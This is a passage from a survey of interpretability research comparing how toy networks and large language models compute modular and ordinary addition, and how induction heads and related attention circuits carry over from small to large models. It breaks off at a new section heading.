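*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argues that both earlier groups described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues treated the hidden layer's multiplication as a black box. Stander and colleagues explained when the two contributions to a neuron cancel, but not how large the total should be when they don't, so a network could fit their description and still perform badly.

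Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices of a representation often do nothing more than rearrange a finite set of vectors. In the standard representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Call such a set B. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ from B, and together these neurons give a candidate answer z for inputs x and y the score

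−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU(vᵀ(b − b′)).

The sum runs over all the pairs, v is a fixed vector, and ReLU, the neurons' usual rule, turns negative numbers into zero. If z is right, ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) is the identity matrix, and the first factor measures how closely b and b′ align. That factor is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but then the second factor is zero, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties. A wrong answer generally lines up vectors that started out different, and some of those pairs carry a penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that, for certain representations, the right answer always gets the highest score.

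This explains why networks learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for standard and ten for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign. Ranking all the representations by the size of this set gives the order of frequency that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

Wu and colleagues then tested explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Their program works as follows:

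1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised version.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

It is always possible to establish the accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 inputs. An explanation is useful here only if it makes some of that work unnecessary. The researchers ran three versions of the test on 100 networks for S5:

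| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |

The 50.4% is an average of two different groups. For 45 of the networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and for about half it guaranteed nothing. Many of the networks that failed did not fit the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

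The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues say some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. Their result on causal tests is more worrying for the field, because it shows that an explanation can pass such tests and still be wrong. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before.

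The two older, less complete descriptions fitted all of the networks examined, but the new, more complete one fitted only about half.

### Agreement at a more abstract level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, instead looked for a description general enough to cover the Clock, the Pizza and cosets. They based it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and only 10 is on both.

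A neuron whose response follows a wave can pick out a coset. With a modulus of 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 1, 7, 13 and the rest of that coset. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the wave never repeats exactly. The neuron responds most strongly to one number and slightly less to numbers at nearby points in the wave's cycle. McCracken and colleagues call this group an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the network combines several frequencies to find the right one.

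They also calculated how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up m cosines whose frequencies are chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, even odds and δ = 0.1, four frequencies suffice. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 only doubles the number, to eight, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of n. In networks trained on moduli that spanned several orders of magnitude, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

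McCracken and colleagues tested ordinary layered networks and transformers with one to four layers. They could generally replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although later transformer layers needed more complicated waves. With a modulus of 66, networks of every design favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the inputs were a clear exception to logarithmic growth, since they learned all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. The researchers limit their claim accordingly and say they do not know why adding a layer or a trainable encoding makes such a difference.

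Most of the same team later argued that the Clock and the Pizza were never really separate. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped together all the neurons in a network's first hidden layer that share a frequency. The input to each neuron is approximately

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles for the two numbers, and the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the whole group depends on only two quantities, cos θₐ + cos θ_b and sin θₐ + sin θ_b. These give the Pizza midpoint, doubled in length, and over all the inputs they fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group needs all four quantities (cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b), which trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines and the two sines turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is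 a linear projection of the torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a frequency group, as expected for a disc. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases had very similar distributions in transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally, and that the universality hypothesis may be true after all.

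Their appendices still show some difference between the two kinds of transformer. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how sensitive the scores are to each of the two inputs, still separated them strongly on average, though not in every case. With ordinary attention, a few neurons also contained a term that depends directly on a + b, as the Clock requires. The evidence therefore supports a difference of degree better than no difference at all.

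### Choosing a level of description

An obvious objection is that universality can always be rescued by describing the networks more abstractly. In the extreme case, all networks that add correctly have something in common, namely that they add correctly. For modular addition, the answer depends on the level of description as follows:

| Description | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| They give the right sum | Yes, once training has succeeded |
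| They combine approximate cosets | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Their first layer forms a torus or a projection of one | Largely, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| They use the Clock or the Pizza | It depends on attention and width, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| They use particular frequencies | No, these change with the seed |

The objection has some force against approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge in an appendix that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore gives a new name to the finding that neurons follow waves but adds no evidence. One would also expect logarithmic growth from any network that adds up a few cosines. The preference for exact cosets is better evidence for the comparison with the Chinese remainder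 theorem, because a network could easily have lacked that preference. The extension to permutations is more tentative, since it relies on the coset account that Wu and colleagues found incomplete.

The torus description excludes more, including a first layer that already represents the sum as a point on a circle, as in the Clock. But calling the disc a projection of the torus hides a practical difference. The torus has a separate point for every pair of inputs, while the disc puts all pairs of opposite numbers at its centre, whatever their sum. Predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong would require knowing which of the two it used.

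McCracken and colleagues recognise that researchers have often left the word "similar" undefined. They cite neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows and how it physically carries it out. They compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method for searching a set of connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. This is a reasonable defence if the shared procedure is specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. *Zoom In* had set a much stricter standard for universality, requiring the same features to be joined by the same pattern of weights, and these networks do not meet it.

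An explanation can also take a form other than a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, as finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states.

A loose description gives researchers less to carry over from toy models to a frontier model. "Look for periodic features that narrow down the answer" is a useful hint, but it does not predict a circuit. These papers also do not test the hint at scale, because their largest networks had only four layers and did only arithmetic. Only a concept transferred among these networks, and they are about as far from a frontier language model as the original permutation networks were.

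### Several explanations for one network

Experiments on tiny networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) cast doubt on whether each network has one correct explanation for researchers to find. The paper examines two strategies. Researchers can first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, or they can start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network's activity. Neither strategy gave a unique result. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it.

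Even a simple task can be computed in more than one way. A network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on might compute "at least one, but not both". It might instead compute "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both calculations give the same outputs, and a large enough network could contain both.

One reply, which the paper considers, is that an explanation may not need to be unique, since any faithful explanation will serve if the aim is to predict what a network will do. This works less well for safety, where someone may want to remove a mechanism or show that it is absent, because removing one circuit achieves little if another can do the same job. The paper also cites a proposal that explanations should satisfy several complementary criteria. Wu and colleagues' proofs could supply one of them, since they favor explanations that are both accurate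 and economical. But two explanations could give equally good guarantees, so a proof would not show that either was the only correct one.

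## Addition in large language models

Language models learn some arithmetic from ordinary text, so they offer a direct test of whether the rotation algorithm transfers. Placing numbers on a circle suited the toy networks' task because the numbers in it wrapped around to 0. Ordinary addition, such as 36 + 59 = 95, does not wrap around, so there is no obvious reason to place its numbers on a circle.

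A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. Most of the models discussed here treat a small number as a single token, so they have to produce an answer such as 95 in one step instead of column by column. Besides attention layers, the models have MLP layers, blocks of neurons that process one position at a time.

### Waves in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They measured how much each layer raised the score of every possible answer, and found that the scores rose and fell in waves as the candidate answer increased. Researchers call such wave-like components Fourier features. A wave's period is the number of steps before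 it repeats, so a wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

On this account, the model adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with exact checks. Long waves raise the scores of numbers near 95. A wave of period 2 raises the scores of odd numbers, one of period 5 raises those of multiples of 5, and one of period 10 raises those of numbers that end in 5. The nearest other numbers that pass all three checks are 85 and 105, and the long waves raise their scores less. In Zhou and colleagues' own example, 15 + 93, the five largest waves were enough to pick out 108.

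They tested this by filtering the waves out of one kind of layer or both. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Waves removed | Attention layers only | MLP layers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore supply most of the estimate, while the attention layers do more of the exact calculation. The model's errors fit this division. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right, but its answer was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, its answer was off by less than 6.

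When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy and had no short waves. GPT-2 small, also trained from random weights, reached 54%. When they gave GPT-2 small the number representations that GPT-2 had learned from text and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% with all five seeds.

This complicates the case for toy models, because a network trained only on ordinary addition, the closest toy version of the task, would have suggested that periodic features play no part. A network trained on a different task, addition on a clock, was a better guide. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers a partial explanation. If a model has to write a long number as several tokens, each token is a sum modulo 1000, so the model must solve a clock problem and represents numbers on circles. If the answer fits in one token, several strategies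 work, and training leads to one of them more or less at random.

Zhou and colleagues also looked inside two models that they had not trained further, Phi-2 and GPT-J, and found similar waves. They could not do this for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, whose weights are private, so their only evidence for those models was the pattern of errors. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. These models therefore got the last digit right more reliably than the rest, which is compatible with Fourier features but also with many other methods of adding. Forgetting to carry, for example, also produces errors that are multiples of 10.

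### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made the strongest case that the toy algorithm itself had transferred. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 without extra training. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

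They first recorded GPT-J's activity for each number from 0 to 360. It varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and for numbers below 100 it also contained a component that grew in a nearly straight line. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, so they proposed that the model represents a number a by nine quantities:

- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

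To fit the helix, they compressed the activity at each layer to 100 dimensions and used linear regression to find the matrix that best turns the nine quantities into that activity. A good fit does not prove that the model uses the helix, so they also tested the effect of inserting it into the model. If GPT-J is given 12 + 59, for example, they replace its activity at the first number with the helix for 36 and measure how much the score for 95 (36 + 59) rises. At the best layer, the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for the replacement number. The rise was 6.13 with a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activity, which assumes no particular shape, and 3.09 with a polynomial curve.

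A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity harmed addition about as much as removing all the activity at that point. These results are good evidence that the helix matters for addition. The helix describes numbers less well in general, and it did worse than the summary that assumed no shape on three of five other tasks, including division by 5. The first step of the analysis was also fragile, because the peak at period 2 disappeared when the researchers used 361 numbers instead of 360. They kept that period because the interventions supported it.

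For 36 + 59, each circle does a small clock sum:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less whole turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The straight-line component separates 95 from 195. With exact angles, the circle of period 100 would be enough to identify the last two digits, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would cause mistakes. The shorter periods help tell neighbouring numbers apart. If the scores were the sum of four equally weighted cosines, as in the toy algorithm, 95 would score 4, and 94 and 96 would score only 1.12. However, 85 and 105 would score 3.81.

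When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, which would make answers 10 too low more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no such link, and they attribute the errors to the stage at which the model turns the helix into scores.

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0, and the work is spread over them as follows:

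1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's position in the text.
2. A few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

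Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. The model could still complete 80% of the test problems using about 1% of its neurons, with the rest held at their average activity. Replacing the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves gave about three quarters of the performance of the real inputs.

Step 3 remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities from the toy account, but they could not isolate that calculation in the model. This matters because the Clock and the Pizza differ in this step. The evidence supports helices before and after the addition, but it does not establish that the whole procedure is the Clock, as the paper calls it. The fit for the sum was weakest in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. The researchers think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because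 its MLP layers have a different design.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of inputs and found that many neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

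The rules fall into a few types. Some neurons respond to a range of values, some to numbers with a particular remainder (e.g. even numbers), and some to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Others respond when the two inputs are equal. For 36 + 59, one neuron might respond to sums between 80 and 110, another to odd sums and a third to sums ending in 5. Each slightly raises the score of 95, along with the scores of many wrong answers, and the model outputs 95 because it has the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

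An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. The criterion was fairly loose, since the inputs that most activated a neuron had to overlap by only 60% with those the rule predicted, and the researchers had chosen the types of rule by eye. Their ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 points, and generally lowered accuracy less on other problems. Other rules also supported the right answer, so accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem than when they removed the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

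They also found a plausible reason for the models' mistakes. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, it had more relevant neurons, on average, than when it got one right, but together those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. A model that relies on a bag of rules can fail in this way even when it has a rule for the problem.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They used attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features influence one another on a single prompt, and found two main paths from the inputs to the answer.

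One path handles approximate size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles the last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that particular combination, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.)

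The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the other path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That answer would fit the model having added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, so the explanation may fit the first result partly by luck.

The feature for 6 + 9 is like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs an intermediate step, such as detectors for particular combinations of digits, because no single step can produce a clean detector for "the sum is 5" from separate information about the two inputs. Before a neuron or feature applies its cut-off, it adds up contributions from each input, so its total for 1 + 4 plus its total for 2 + 3 must equal its total for 1 + 3 plus its total for 2 + 4. If the first two totals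 both exceed the cut-off, at least one of the other two must as well, so a feature that is active for both sums that make 5 is also active for a sum that makes 4 or 6.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, which a study that used only arithmetic prompts could not have found. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active just before the end time of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It also helped predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

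### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Any property that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can be written as a combination of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 therefore shows up as short waves in a Fourier analysis, while one that responds to sums between 80 and 110 shows up mostly as long waves. Anthropic's researchers likewise described their features as low-precision and high-precision versions of the helix method, and said their findings broadly agreed with those of Nikankin and colleagues.

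Finding the right periods also does not show that a model rotates anything, because a memorised table of last digits would produce the same ones. *Convergent Evolution* makes the general point that language models can have similar periodic representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in how those representations function.

The remaining conflict is over whether the model applies a single rule to all pairs of numbers or relies on many special cases. The methods used so far are not well suited to settling it, because each produces a description in its own terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves, Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into types of rule, and Anthropic's method describes everything as features that are on or off. The question hardly matters for last digits, because there are only 100 pairs and a complete table gives the same answers as a rule. Neither account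 is complete. Some of Claude's features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, which the helix does not describe, and Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as a real but partial explanation.

Longer numbers probably require a different method. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer toy model to add numbers digit by digit. It handled the digits in parallel, using different algorithms for different positions. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues later found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in large language models, even in some that read a three-digit number as one token. Toy models had suggested at least two ways of adding, and both have some support in large models, but the toy results alone could not have shown which would apply where.

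### Six months after August

The fairest test of the rotation algorithm would be a task in ordinary language that wraps around, such as finding which month comes six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does not use rotation to answer such questions. In this example, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The toy result had suggested that the model would rotate August by six places, because earlier work had shown that it arranges the months in a circle.

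Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activity from one prompt to another. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February. When they copied activity from questions about months into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct at this stage, though both lead to September. The circle of months appeared at the final position only several layers after the addition.

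The addition itself still used waves, but with periods of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers instead of 12. The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP layer, that helped add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons formed separate groups, each computing the sum for one period. Most neurons in the toy networks also dealt with a single frequency, so this is the closest match in detail between the toy circuit and a large model. It may not be the complete mechanism, because the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers.

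Small networks trained on modular arithmetic still learn the toy mechanism. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the inputs to a small model's neurons almost exactly matched the expected sum of two waves whose periods were set by the modulus. Llama-3.1-8B instead reused the ordinary addition it had learned from text, and it was surprisingly bad at explicit modular arithmetic with moduli 7, 12 and 24.

### What the toy result was good for

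Kantamneni and Tegmark took their hypothesis directly from the toy work, and Zhou and colleagues noted that the waves they found agreed with it. Researchers would probably have found periodic features without it. The waves in GPT-2-XL were visible in a plain chart of the scores, and Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for remainders and last digits by plotting activity without assuming any waves. All of these researchers could already have read the toy papers, however, so this cannot be tested. The toy result most likely saved time, and it supplied the idea that a model might add by combining angles, which a chart of last digits does not suggest.

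Research on modular addition in toy networks did not reveal the estimate of size that large models compute alongside the exact digits, since numbers in modular arithmetic have no overall size. It also made networks seem to differ more than the large models do. In addition modulo 113, all the frequencies are interchangeable, but people write ordinary numbers in base ten, which makes periods of 2, 5 and 10 special. Those periods recur in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Phi-2, Pythia and Llama, so the large models are more alike in this respect than the toy networks were. Chughtai and colleagues' evidence against strong universality is a poor guide to addition in large models, because the arbitrariness they measured came partly from the symmetry of the task.

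The idea of representing numbers by periodic components transferred from toy models, and so did Fourier analysis as a method. The mechanism transferred only in outline, with several periods each contributing part of the answer. Researchers have traced the periodic components inside models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the narrow rules in one of 70 billion. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was the smaller, cheaper model in its 2024 range. All of these models are well behind today's frontier.

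## Attention circuits traced from small models to large ones

The models in this section learned from ordinary text, unlike the toy networks trained to add, so the main question is whether the small models' circuits also appear in larger ones.

The circuits consist mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another. One part of a head's weights determines where it attends, and another determines what it copies. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, hoping to find simple patterns that would also apply to larger models.

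### How an induction head works

The best-known of these patterns is the induction head, which completes the sequence A B … A with B. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, a two-layer model predicts "Dursley" as follows:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token" head copies information from each position to the next one. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came before it.
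2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in the second layer compares the current token with this stored information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "Dursley".
3. The induction head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the score for "Dursley".

A one-layer model can't do this because a head compares only what two positions contain, and without the first head, the position of "Dursley" contains nothing about "Mrs". The one-layer models in the study relied on something closer to a large table of tokens that tend to go together. An induction head, by contrast, works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

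Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also checked the weights and found that the part controlling attention favours matching tokens, while the part controlling copying tends to raise the score of the token it reads. They described the lack of MLP layers as a major weakness of the work.

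### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

In the follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) went much further and proposed that induction heads might account for most of large models' in-context learning, their ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. They measured this ability as the model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. Their hypothesis included induction heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

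They studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. This let them look for induction heads in a model of any size, but a head can pass the test without using the three steps above. In GPT-2, they had seen signs of a different algorithm that produces the same behaviour, in which the first head copies the position of the earlier "Mrs" and the second head moves that position forward by one.

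Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly, early in training. In the same period, the measure of in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The models also began to make the mistakes expected of induction heads. For example, in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter", and a model got worse at predicting "Potter".

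This was only a correlation, since other mechanisms could have formed at the same time. To test for causation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position could include information about the token before it without a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they had not done before, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time from trained small models, and found that nearly all in-context learning in those without MLP layers depended on induction heads.

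They did not do these ablations on their full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes longer to run. By their estimate, the cost of a full set grows as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times larger costs about ten thousand times as much to test. They rated the strength of their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
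|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines of text that followed the same template, and placed about 65% of its attention on the right earlier lines. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning those heads account for.

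The rest of the case for large models was extrapolation. All the measurements looked alike in small and large models, and Olsson and colleagues asked why none of the measurements would show a change in mechanism if one occurred somewhere in between. One possible answer they gave is that large models have many more heads, so other combinations of heads could form in the same period and contribute more to the models' behavior.

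### Which heads learn from examples

Something like this seems to have happened, at least for few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by in-context learning. A few-shot prompt gives a model several examples of a task, such as ten words with their opposites, and then a new word whose opposite the model has to supply. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with another type, function-vector heads, in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

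Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. To find them, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They gave the model prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples were useless, and inserted the head's average output. If this raised the probability of the right answer, the head was carrying information about the task.

The two types of head are mostly distinct. The top 2% of heads of each type did not overlap in seven of the 12 models. However, most function-vector heads scored higher on the induction test than at least 90% of all heads. This overlap in behaviour probably misled earlier researchers, who saw few-shot accuracy fall when they removed induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation on 19 tasks but kept the strongest function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters,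 removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did a lot of harm even when the strongest induction heads stayed in place.

In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, but function-vector heads mattered increasingly more as models grew. On the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though this difference shrank in larger models. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Olsson and colleagues had noted both meanings of in-context learning and chosen the one based on loss. Few-shot accuracy was not among their main measurements, which helps explain why none of those measurements showed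 a change between small and large models.

In Pythia, a public family of language models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

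They regard their results as a challenge to strong universality, but their evidence is about scale, and the models contain induction heads at every size. A researcher who had studied a small model would have been right to expect induction heads in the large ones but wrong to conclude that these heads explain few-shot learning. The largest model in the comparison was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, which is far less capable than today's frontier models. The largest published check here for induction heads alone was on the 13-billion-parameter model, apart from Nanda's remark that he had seen them in Chinchilla.

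### A circuit for choosing between two names

Induction heads also turn up as one part of a larger circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small chooses the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred it to "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. A simple rule is enough: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. The circuit follows it in three main steps:

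1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both pass on the information that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred.
2. At the last word, "to", a group called S-inhibition heads picks up this information and makes the next group attend less to "John". (S stands for the subject of the second clause.)
3. Name-mover heads therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

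Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced what one head sends along a particular route with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the right answer's lead over the wrong one dropped, the route mattered. They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. When they held all the other heads at their average activity, the circuit kept 87% of the lead.

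This is a high score for faithfulness, but the circuit was incomplete. Removing all three name-mover heads reduced the lead by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Two other heads push against the right answer. The hardest test searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. In the worst case, the difference was 87% as large as the model's original lead. The study also left the role of the MLP layers largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

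The account led to a successful prediction. If the model chooses a name by detecting repeats, repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while repeating "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have made this prediction without knowing the circuit.

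The induction heads here supply a position that other heads use, rather than copying the next token to the output as they did in the two-layer model. Knowing about induction heads helped the researchers recognise these components, but not work out what they were for.

GPT-2 small has only 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but it is not a toy model, because it learned from ordinary text, can do many things, and is not completely understood by anyone. Wang and colleagues also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them attended to neither name, so the larger model seemed to do something more complicated.

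### The same algorithm in different heads

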